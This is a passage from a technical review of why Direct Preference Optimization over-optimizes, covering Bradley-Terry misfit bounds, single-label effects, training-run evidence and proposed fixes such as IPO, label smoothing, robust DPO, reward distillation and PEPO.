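This sum is zero whenever the log-odds add up as Bradley–Terry requires. In the earlier example, where the population violates the model with preference probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85, the curl is 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.73, or about 1.04. The triangle-curl, written $\mathcal{I}$, is the average squared curl when the three responses are drawn independently from the distribution behind the dataset.

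Wills and colleagues use this quantity to bound DPO's excess loss, which is its expected logistic loss on new comparisons minus the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. With probability at least 1 − α over datasets of n labels,

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; A + \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24} + 8R_n + 2\log\!\big(1+e^{2B}\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The term A reflects limited model capacity and shrinks as the network grows. The triangle-curl term reflects Bradley–Terry misfit, and neither a larger network nor more data reduces it. The remaining terms, $R_n$ and the square root, are estimation error. $R_n$ measures how well the network can fit random noise, so it may grow with capacity. The square root shrinks with more labels.

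The team also proves that the excess loss is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$ if all the true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Misfit therefore adds loss that better training cannot remove, although the bound is weak when some preferences are nearly certain. At δ = 0.01, the misfit term in the upper bound is 2,500 times the lower bound.

For the four-response table of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, with responses sampled evenly, a direct calculation gives a triangle-curl of about 6.5. This adds 0.27 to the upper bound, even though DPO's optimum for this table is finite.

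The theorem does not cover p\* = 1, the case most favorable to the Bradley–Terry explanation, because Wills and colleagues require finite log-odds. They leave relaxing this requirement to future work. They also clip every score to between −B and B, so no gap can exceed 2B, and the loss on a pair with one label is lowest at 2B instead of at infinity.

The last term of the bound grows almost in proportion to B. With 10,000 labels and α = 0.05, this term is about 0.06 for B = 1 and 0.27 for B = 5. At B = 13 it exceeds 0.69, the loss from predicting one half for every pair, so the bound is uninformative. Without clipping, B is unlimited and the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound therefore includes the effect of labeling each pair once as estimation error, but it applies only after clipping has removed the divergence.

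### When the policy cannot express the rewards

DPO can also fail when Bradley–Terry holds and labels are unlimited. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study policies that cannot represent every set of rewards. They prove that DPO then finds the policy whose implicit rewards are closest to the true rewards, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the dataset.

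Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1.$$

The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. Raising the first response's probability relative to the third necessarily lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO matches their true reward difference of 1 by setting βθ close to 1. At β = 1, the first response gets about 67% of the probability, the third gets about 24%, and the second, which is the best, gets only about 9%. The average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85.

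The outcome depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If all three pairs appear equally often, the optimum is βθ ≈ −0.43, and the policy correctly favors the second response. RLHF with an accurate reward model would also move θ in the right direction, because it averages rewards over the policy's own responses, so it does not depend on how often annotators compared each pair.

No gap diverges in this example, and neither label noise nor Bradley–Terry misfit contributes to the failure. Gopalan and colleagues study rewards that a particular policy cannot represent. Wills and colleagues, who study preferences that no rewards can represent, describe that problem as complementary to their own. A policy with a separate parameter for every response would avoid the failure, but the same flexibility lets gaps diverge when response pairs are disjoint and each is labeled once.

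## What training runs on language models show

Researchers usually train for only a few passes through the data, so a reward gap that would grow without bound if training never stopped may still be small when a run ends. To explain why a model gets worse in practice, we need to know how far training gets and what happens along the way.

### The over-optimization curves

The main early evidence comes from the 2024 summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, for one pass through about 92,000 labeled pairs, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss at seven values of β each. They then measured win rates against the dataset's summaries on 256 held-out posts. A win rate near 50% on that many posts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between runs mean little.

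Models trained with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all over-optimized, with win rates that rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference policy. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest at a given β, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately. Win rates fell less with IPO than with the other two losses, and hardly at all at 6.9 billion parameters. DPO and the hinge loss gave similar curves on a second model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on dialogue data.

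The team fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

which peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It halved the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. DPO and RLHF therefore decline in a similar pattern, but many mechanisms could produce a hump of this shape.

Rafailov and colleagues report that the hinge loss performed much like DPO, even though it doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula and stops increasing a pair's gap once it reaches 1. This result is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on an infinite optimum.

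### Comparing methods at equal KL

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues predicted that β would fail to control how far DPO moves the model from its reference. In these runs, however, the final KL divergence clearly depended on β for all three losses. This is expected far from the limit, because DPO's gradient on a pair fades once β times the log-ratio difference h reaches a few units. With β ten times larger, the gradient fades at one tenth the value of h.

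IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO at the same β, partly because its target gap is smaller. The next table gives the optimal gaps for an isolated pair. It includes two versions of IPO because Rafailov and colleagues use a target gap of 1 instead of the original one half.

| Loss | Optimal gap, one label | Optimal gap, p\* = 0.8, unlimited labels | h at β = 0.1, p\* = 0.8, unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
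| DPO | infinite | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| Hinge loss | 1 or more | 1 | 10 |
| IPO, target 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| IPO, target ½ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 |

On a pair with p\* = 0.8 and unlimited labels, IPO with a target of 1 at β = 0.1 has the same optimum as DPO at β = 0.23. With the original target, the matching DPO β is 0.46. In the unlimited-label column, the hinge loss is also closer to DPO than to IPO, which fits the reported results better than the one-label column does.

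A run that stays close to the reference policy can't show a decline that happens further away. IPO's flat curve at 6.9 billion parameters might mean that it produces better summaries at a given distance, or only that it stays closer to the reference policy. Distinguishing the two requires comparing win rates at the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues plot win rate against KL, but their stated conclusion about IPO concerns runs with the same β.

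### DPO and IPO with tuned settings

Another fair test is to compare the methods at their own best settings. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons against the dataset's summaries and IPO 91.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, DPO scored 19.0% and IPO 19.1% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. They also plotted quality against KL for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the methods' confidence intervals overlapped.

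UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which is probably more consistent than a group of people. If so, many of its preferences are close to certain, which is where the Bradley–Terry explanation predicts IPO's largest advantage. The tie between DPO and IPO is evidence against a large practical advantage. It doesn't show that the methods are equally likely to over-optimize when badly tuned, because comparing them at their best settings leaves out the runs that over-optimized.

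Comparisons with less tuning give inconsistent results. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs built from the models' own attempts at grade-school math problems, with β fixed at 0.1. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model size | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 81.4 |

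The difference at 7 billion parameters is less than two standard errors for a test of 1,319 problems. Li also compared 20 DPO-style losses at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, and none did significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. Methods trained with the same β can end up at different KL divergences from the reference model, so even a reliable difference could come from how far each method moved the model.

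Rho found a much larger difference, in the opposite direction from what IPO's design would suggest. Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Reddit summaries and compared several methods with MADPO, Rho's own method, which adjusts the strength of training for each pair. MADPO's win rate minus its loss rate was 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and 65 to 68 against IPO. This suggests that IPO did far worse than DPO, although Rho reports no direct comparison of the two. Rho chose β from only three values, all 0.1 or lower. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched more widely and found that the two methods tied on the same task, so Rho's settings probably account for much of IPO's poor result.

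The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that data usually matters more than small differences between DPO-like losses. It also warns that raw IPO and DPO losses are on different scales and recommends comparing accuracy and reward gaps instead.

### Why single labels don't explain an early decline

The early peak that Rafailov and colleagues found under weak KL regularization came after about 180 updates at a batch size of 128. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 updates, and training had not yet repeated any pair when the peak came.

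Repetition matters because of how a single label enters the gradient. Take a pair that the model has not yet trained on, with a current gap of z. Let the label I be 1 with probability p\* and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to z is σ(z) − I, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z) - I] = \sigma(z) - p^*.$$

This is exactly the gradient that unlimited labels would give. The same holds for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ, because the chain rule multiplies both sides by ∂z/∂θ, and neither z nor that derivative depends on a label the model hasn't been trained on. On average, a first pass through fresh pairs therefore follows the gradient of the loss computed with true preference probabilities. For a pair with p\* = 0.8, that loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39.

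A second pass breaks the equality because the gap now depends on the label. Suppose the first pass left a pair with p\* = 0.8 at z = −1 because its one label favored the less popular response. A fresh label would give an expected gradient of 0.27 − 0.8 = −0.53, so training would on average raise the gap toward its correct, positive sign. The old label gives 0.27 − 0 = +0.27, so training makes the gap more negative.

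Single labels still add noise to the first pass. At p\* = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4 for one label and 0.13 for the mean of ten. Averaging over a batch of 128 pairs with one label each reduces the noise in anything the pairs have in common to about 0.035, compared with an initial signal of 0.3. Noise specific to one pair doesn't average out this way and could do some harm.

The argument also has two gaps. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales gradients, so the expected update isn't exactly proportional to the expected gradient. And if developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, it already contains some information about the labels. But neither gap seems likely to turn a sound average gradient into a large decline within 180 updates. One label per pair is therefore not enough to explain a decline this early.

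In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. A GPT-4 judge compared the trained model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the reference model. The trained model's win rate rose at first and then fell while its loss on held-out pairs was still falling, which means it was still getting better at predicting new labels. If memorized labels had caused the decline in quality, the held-out loss should have risen.

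This result comes from one model on one dataset, but it fits the view that preference data don't fully determine the policy, so the loss on labeled pairs can improve while the probability of other text changes in harmful ways. Pairs on which every annotator would agree could also widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses during a first pass, since more labels wouldn't change the gradient on those pairs. That would not explain why performance declined with the hinge loss much as it did with DPO.

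In the summarization runs, the model may go wrong so early partly because it relies on response length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a response predicted its log-ratio on held-out prompts. Length predicted it much better for the 1-billion-parameter models than for larger ones, and better under tight KL regularization than under loose. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features and extrapolates too far from them. Length can't be the only cause, because a version of DPO with a length penalty also over-optimized.

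A DPO model's accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relationship to its win rate, and training loss predicted win rate no better. IPO models with higher accuracy had slightly higher win rates, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, the relationship disappeared.

### How far training is from the limit

If every gap on the training pairs were infinite, the model would give every preferred response a higher probability than its rejected partner. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which the model does this. Ranking accuracy differs from the accuracy of the implicit rewards, which compares each probability with its value under the reference policy. Many preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, had ranking accuracies below 60% on most of the datasets tested. On one set of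 human comparisons, Zephyr's ranking accuracy was 41.5% before DPO and 42.1% after.

Those pairs may not have been in Zephyr's training data, so the team's own runs are better evidence. They trained the Pythia model for five passes and tracked 1,000 of its training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, so training was still far from the limit.

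Chen and colleagues also estimate the ranking accuracy that perfect optimization would give. They start from DPO's optimum for an isolated pair, where a larger β means a smaller change in the odds. For Zephyr they report an ideal accuracy of at least 90% at every β from 0.01 to 10, which is hard to reconcile with that optimum. They replace unanimous preferences with a probability of about 0.999, so at β = 10 the optimum only doubles the odds, even for a unanimous pair. The reference model ranks about 42% of pairs correctly, and complete responses usually differ in probability by far more than a factor of two, so doubling the odds should correct few rankings. Chen and colleagues may therefore overstate how far DPO falls short of the ideal, but their finding that DPO rarely corrects a ranking doesn't depend on this estimate.

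A policy with low ranking accuracy can be far from the limit and still have moved far from its reference model. In one HH-RLHF pair, the preferred response is a long answer about private networks and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 457.6 higher than the long answer's. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 4.6 would multiply the odds of the long answer over the short one by about 10²⁰, but the policy would still rank the pair wrongly.

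The losses that the team prints for individual pairs give a rough idea of actual gap sizes. A DPO loss of L corresponds to a gap of

$$z = -\log(e^L - 1).$$

For three pairs on which the reference model strongly favored the rejected response, the losses at the best checkpoint were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, which correspond to gaps of about −3.0, −2.1 and −0.5. Three pairs at the other extreme had losses of 0.16, 0.052 and 0.003, or gaps of about 1.8, 2.9 and 5.8. The gaps are approximate because the losses are averages over three runs. Six selected pairs can't represent the dataset, but all six gaps are in single digits, and half of them go against the label. If each pair had its own parameter, training could never move a gap against its label, so updates from other pairs must have outweighed these pairs' own updates.

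### What happens when the data repeat

Chen and colleagues also report that in the five-pass runs, the training loss kept falling and the reward gap kept widening, except on pairs that the model went from ranking correctly to ranking incorrectly during training. Most of their GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first pass. After that, these models fitted the training labels better while predicting new labels worse. Ranking accuracy on the training data improved substantially only well after validation loss had begun to rise.

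The single-label explanation predicts this timing. Fresh labels keep the average gradient correct during the first pass, and reusing those labels in later passes lets the model memorize individual judgments. But a flexible model can overfit a small dataset even when every label is reliable, so the rise in validation loss doesn't by itself show that having one label per pair is the cause.

Win rate fell during the first pass, while predictions of new labels were improving. Validation loss rose later, which means that those predictions were getting worse. A developer who stops training at the lowest validation loss avoids most of the decline in predictions, but the win rate may already have fallen.

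### Learning from noisy labels in a limited number of steps

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze DPO, IPO, the hinge loss and related losses when training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In their main noise model, each label is flipped with probability ε. If every pair has p\* = 0.8 and the majority preference counts as correct, collecting one label per pair gives ε = 0.2.

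They measure error as the share of new pairs on which the reward gap has the wrong sign. The theorem treats preference learning as a choice between two one-token responses, with prompts of two types that favor opposite answers. The model's internal representations of each type cluster around a direction. Let N be the number of labels, d the dimension of the representations and γ a measure of how tightly they cluster. If the two directions are far enough apart and

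$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then with high probability the error is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant c. At d = 512, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹⁵ when γ = 1 but 0.47 when γ = 1/8. The guarantee is thus very strong for tightly clustered data and nearly empty for diffuse data.

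These different losses behave alike because they all push in the same direction at a gap of zero, where the slope is −½ for DPO and −1 for both the hinge loss and IPO. For all three, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the average push by 1 − 2ε but leaves the noise about as large. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

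Im and Li trained Llama models for two passes on statements about particular behaviors, with label flip rates from 0 to 0.5. As the flip rate rose, accuracy fell similarly for DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. Accuracy stayed high over a wider range of flip rates on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's representations of the two types of statement were far apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. An instruction-tuned model separated the types better than a base model of the same size and tolerated more noise.

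These results support the idea that shared parameters let a model recover the majority preference from single, unreliable labels. They provide little evidence about whether the gap diverges, because a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 100 count as equally correct. They also do not measure the quality of longer outputs, where the probability of unlabeled text matters most.

None of these teams varied the number of labels per pair while keeping the prompts and responses fixed. Varying the flip rate is only a partial substitute, because it changes how often a label is wrong without changing how many labels a pair has. The direct experiment is difficult to run on public data because, as Chen and colleagues noted in 2024, most preference datasets either use one rater per pair or release only the combined judgment of several.

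## What each explanation implies for the proposed fixes

If the Bradley–Terry model causes DPO's overfitting, developers should change the loss. If labeling each pair only once causes it, they should collect more labels per pair or trust each label less. If preference data leave the policy undetermined, neither change is enough, because the loss must also constrain text that nobody labeled. Most published fixes combine these changes, so we need some arithmetic to see which problem each fix solves.

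### IPO with unlimited labels

IPO gives every labeled pair a finite target gap and requires no extra labels or computation, but it doesn't converge to the Bradley–Terry optimum even with unlimited data. For an isolated pair with unlimited labels, its optimal gap is p\* − 0.5. At p\* = 0.8 and β = 1, this gap is 0.3, compared with 1.39 for Bradley–Terry, so IPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 1.35 instead of 4. If the reference policy made the rejected response twice as likely as the preferred one, DPO would reverse their order, but IPO would not.

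Lowering β doesn't remove IPO's bias, because real datasets mix pairs that need different values of β. To match DPO at β = 1, IPO needs a β of about 0.25 for a pair with p\* = 0.6, 0.22 for p\* = 0.8 and 0.11 for p\* = 0.99. This is a problem for a developer who wants to recover Bradley–Terry rewards, but IPO's optimum is right for one who wants to maximize the average probability of winning.

Fisch and colleagues point out another odd property of IPO, which is that more evidence for a ranking can shrink the gap between the responses. Suppose one label prefers a to b and another prefers b to c. With a target gap of one half, IPO puts a ahead of c by 1. Adding a third label that prefers a to c shrinks the lead to 0.67. With ten responses, labeling every pair instead of only neighboring ones shrinks the lead of the best over the worst from 4.5 to 0.9. The smaller lead is the correct one under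 IPO's objective, since its derivation assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. IPO therefore overestimates the lead when a dataset leaves out most of the possible comparisons.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps the Bradley–Terry link but treats each label as less certain. With an assumed error rate ε of 0.1, the optimal gap is 2.20, and one particular ε reproduces IPO's target. Eric Mitchell proposed it for DPO in a 2023 note, as conservative DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how it relates to a likelihood with a built-in error rate. By Jensen's inequality, the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the loss from that likelihood. The smoothed loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap, even though the loss it bounds keeps falling as the gap grows.

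Label smoothing requires no extra labels, but a fixed ε gives every pair the same target and can't identify the misleading labels. If a developer knows each pair's preference probability, that probability can replace 1 − ε as a soft label, and the optimal reward gap is then the true log-odds. This fix follows from the single-label explanation and doesn't require collecting many labels for each pair.

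*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that this loss fits preferences well but produces worse text. The team took soft labels from the probabilities that PaLM 2-L, a large language model, assigned to each answer, and rounded them to get hard labels. It then trained a smaller model with each of several losses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against PaLM 2-L's own responses, as judged by PaLM 2-L. The geometric loss, the team's own method, uses soft labels to rescale the gap.

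| Dataset | DPO, hard labels | Smoothed DPO, soft labels | Geometric loss, soft labels | IPO, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.1 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 56.2 |

Smoothed DPO did clearly worse than DPO on the planning data, where many soft labels were only moderately confident. But of the three DPO-style losses, it predicted preferences best on average across pairs from several sources. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on pairs like those in its training data to 62% on pairs that included GPT-4's responses.

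The team attributes this to a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. Its toy example has 100 actions, with the training data concentrated around two of them. Smoothed DPO recovered the rewards accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action had a low reward. That policy is proportional to the data distribution times the exponential of the reward, which is the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1. If its most likely action is poor, β is too large for the developer's purpose. DPO did better because it exaggerated the rewards, which has much the same effect as lowering β. The same could be true of the language models, since soft labels produce smaller gaps than hard ones at the same β.

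The experiment still counts against a simple version of the single-label explanation. Replacing hard labels with accurate probabilities gave every pair a finite optimum, but the text did not improve. The geometric loss, which has no finite minimum on a labeled pair, beat DPO on all four datasets. However, the hard labels were made by rounding the judge's probabilities, so they always matched its majority preference and had none of the random errors that come from asking one annotator.

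Smoothing may work better in a separate reward model, where a small gap between two responses' rewards doesn't necessarily mean a small change in the policy. Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models on movie-review preferences with 40% of the labels flipped, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write positive reviews. The policy's average true reward was 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 without it.

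### Robust DPO

The main proposal of Chowdhury and colleagues is robust DPO, which corrects for label flips instead of softening the labels. If a known share ε of labels is flipped at random, the loss on an observed label is

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The robust DPO loss, averaged over the random label flips, equals the DPO loss on the clean label. Label smoothing lacks this property because it adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it.

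The subtraction in robust DPO's loss makes divergence worse. As the gap z grows, log σ(z) approaches zero while log σ(−z) falls roughly as −z, so the loss on a pair with one label falls toward minus infinity, whereas DPO's loss stays above zero. The gradient also doesn't fade to zero, because robust DPO pushes the gap upward with strength σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is never below 0.125 at ε = 0.1. In the earlier example of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, DPO needs about 485 million steps to reach a gap of 20, while robust DPO needs fewer than 160.

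Several labels per pair do not always help. With an observed preference frequency of p-hat, the optimal gap satisfies

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{\hat p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.1 and p-hat = 0.8, this gives a gap of 1.95, which corrects for the flips as intended. But if nine of ten labels agree, the right-hand side is 1 and the gap diverges, even though the annotators disagreed. The theoretical guarantees avoid the problem by assuming bounded parameters, but these guarantees weaken exponentially as the permitted range grows.

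In the main experiment, the team trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of movie reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and determined which of two continuations was better. The team then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. The next table compares the average reward with the optimal gap for each loss. We calculated the optimal gap for a pair with unlimited labels, 60% of them correct, and assumed that smoothing uses the true flip rate.

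| Loss | Optimal gap | Reward after 200 steps | Reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | infinite | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Smoothed DPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. After 200 steps, before training had repeated any pair, the rewards followed the order of the optimal gaps exactly. The losses with small targets may simply have moved the policy too little. The classifier's preference is certain, and a review can hardly be too positive for it, so an unlimited gap doesn't hurt this score. The team did not report the KL divergence or the quality of the writing, which an unlimited gap might worsen. A lower β might also have raised the other scores.

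On real dialogue data, where the flip rate is unknown, the team tried four values of ε and chose 0.1. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as judge, the win rate improved on the starting model by 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with smoothed DPO. These results support correcting for flipped labels, but not the idea that the correction works by preventing divergence, since it does the opposite.

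### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues also change the labels, but they let the model decide by how much. Their method, iterative data smoothing, trains a reward model as follows:

1. Start with the observed labels, each 0 or 1.
2. Train the rewards for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Move each label part of the way toward the preference probability that the updated model predicts.
4. Repeat with the new labels.

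The method relies on the fact that training changes the gap between two responses faster when annotators have compared them more often. If there are many comparisons, the model learns the observed frequency before the labels change much. If there is only one, the model still predicts a probability near one half, and the label moves toward that prediction before the gap can grow.

We can work out where this ends for an isolated pair. Let a be the model's effective step size, which is proportional to the number of comparisons of the pair, and let η be the step size for the labels. For small steps, the gap z and the average label y change as

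$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a\big(y-\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\eta\big(y-\sigma(z)\big).$$

The sum z/a + y/η therefore stays constant. Training starts with z = 0 and y equal to p-hat, and stops changing when y = σ(z), so the final gap satisfies

$$\hat p - \sigma(z) = \frac{\eta}{a}\,z.$$

This is the condition for the optimum under a ridge penalty with λ = η/a, so the penalty weakens as the number of comparisons grows. This helps in the three-arm example. With λ = 0.01 for the pair with 1,000 comparisons, a similar calculation puts arm 1 about 0.95 ahead of arm 2 and about 0.4 ahead of arm 3, even if the single label favors arm 3.

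Zhu and colleagues state a less favorable theorem, in which the only stationary point is a gap of zero, so the estimate would depend on stopping training in time. But their equations treat minority labels as mirror images of the majority ones, while the algorithm as printed moves all the labels on a pair toward the same prediction. When all the labels agree, their equations also lead to the ridge solution, not to zero.

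In the experiments where ordinary reward models overfitted, the loss on held-out data kept falling with iterative smoothing. Policies trained on the smoothed rewards also kept improving, as measured by the true reward. But the researchers restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, so early stopping may account for part of the gain. In a typical dataset of disjoint pairs with one label each, λ is the same for every pair, so the method would shrink every pair's gap equally, whether its label is sound or misleading.

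### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues replace the label with a number from a separate reward model. Reward distillation trains the policy to match the reward model's difference on each pair by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-z\big)^2\Big].$$

With distillation, the optimal gap is finite whenever the rewards are finite, and it can differ from pair to pair. Apart from the choice of target, IPO is the special case in which the preferred response always has reward 1 and the rejected response always has reward 0. Distillation requires training a reward model and scoring each response once before policy training. It doesn't solve the single-label problem by itself, because the policy would copy any overfitting in the reward model.

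Distillation can also train on unlabeled pairs, since a reward model can score any number of them. If those pairs covered every possible response, the optimal policy would be the RLHF optimum. Distillation on only the original preference pairs leaves all other responses as unconstrained as DPO does.

The pessimistic version addresses both an unreliable reward model and unconstrained text. It keeps a set of plausible reward models and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favorable one. In practice, the training loss uses whichever reward model is closest to the policy's implicit rewards and adds a penalty,

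$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

This penalty grows when the trained policy gives low probability to text that the reference policy often produces, including text outside the labeled pairs. Fisch and colleagues also add it to ordinary DPO. If the labeled responses are used in place of samples from the reference policy, and the preferred response's probability is held fixed, the optimal gap z satisfies σ(−z) = γ/β. For γ = 0.1β, the gap is 2.20, the same as with label smoothing at ε = 0.1.

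The main experiment tested what happens when length misleads the model. The team trained an oracle reward model on human judgments of Reddit summaries, relabeled the dataset with it, and then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set, compared with 61% in the full relabeled data. One variant used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases.

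The team plots the oracle rewards without giving exact values, but it reports significance tests. When longer summaries won at most half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the five-model ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best and again beat both (p < 0.01). Pessimistic DPO, which uses no reward model, did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that a finite gap was not the main reason for their success. The ensemble's advantage on biased data was that the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite length bias, which counteracted the bias in the policy's training set.

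The gains over DPO nearly vanished without an artificial bias. On dialogue data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, distillation from one reward model won 48.2% of comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2%. Distillation from the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

### Methods for poorly covered responses

A finite gap does not protect a policy from a misleading label. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) proves this for problems with three responses whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. It restricts the policies so that no response can be more than e times as likely as another, which rules out divergence. Even so, one misleading comparison of a poor response can leave DPO or IPO with an average reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, however many labels the other responses have. This happens with probability at least 0.099, which is 0.37 times 0.27, the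 probabilities of the same two events that make the three-arm example of Zhu and colleagues fail.

IPO can also provably fail in the opposite way, when one unlucky label makes a good response look bad and IPO then worsens a reference policy that was already the best available. Both failures can occur even though IPO's target gap is finite.

Chi-squared preference optimization, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than DPO does. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio ρ between a response's trained and reference probabilities, this method uses ρ + log ρ. If training changes only the preferred response's probability and leaves the rejected one's fixed, producing a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 requires DPO to raise that probability by a factor of about 22,000, while the chi-squared version needs a factor of only 8.8. A mistaken reward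 therefore moves the policy much less.

The formula alone does not prevent divergence, because log ρ still goes to minus infinity as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The published loss stops rewarding larger gaps only because it clips them at a fixed limit. Its guarantee also assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the reference policy. When Rashidinejad and Tian drop that assumption, chi-squared optimization fails in the same examples as DPO and IPO.

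Another variant adds supervised training on the preferred responses, which counters the fall in their probability that DPO alone permits. It doesn't bound the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses, because pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero still lowers the DPO term of the loss and frees probability for the preferred one.

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, makes two changes. First, it replaces the KL penalty with weighted entropy, which leads to a DPO-like loss plus a term that raises the probability of responses from a chosen baseline policy. For an isolated pair with one label, that term keeps the gap finite only if the baseline sometimes produces the rejected response. Second, it updates the labels during training so that the gradients from unreliable comparisons shrink, much as iterative data smoothing does. POWER-DL beat DPO by up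 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two instruction-following benchmarks, but these gains combine the effects of both changes.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses datasets whose responses came from other models, as most of UltraFeedback's did. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each part with a DPO-like loss. It then puts the resulting models' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each possible response, and renormalizes, so a response becomes much more likely only if all the models raise its probability.

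Taking the minimum across models trained on different parts of the data is a sensible defense against a misleading label, because the label affects only one of the models. If it makes a poor response look good, the other models keep that response's probability low. The minimum doesn't protect against a label that makes a good response look bad, because such a label lowers the minimum. It also helps with text that nobody compared, as long as the models don't all shift probability to the same text.

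The theory behind PEPO also reduces each model's target gap, with a larger reduction when fewer labels support it. With eight of ten labels in favor of one response, the optimal gap is log(8/4) = 0.69 instead of log(8/2) = 1.39. With a single label, the formula gives an infinite reduction, so the proof relies on a separate limit on the gap. The practical version treats the reduction as a tuning parameter, and with any fixed value, the gap on a pair labeled once would have no finite optimum.

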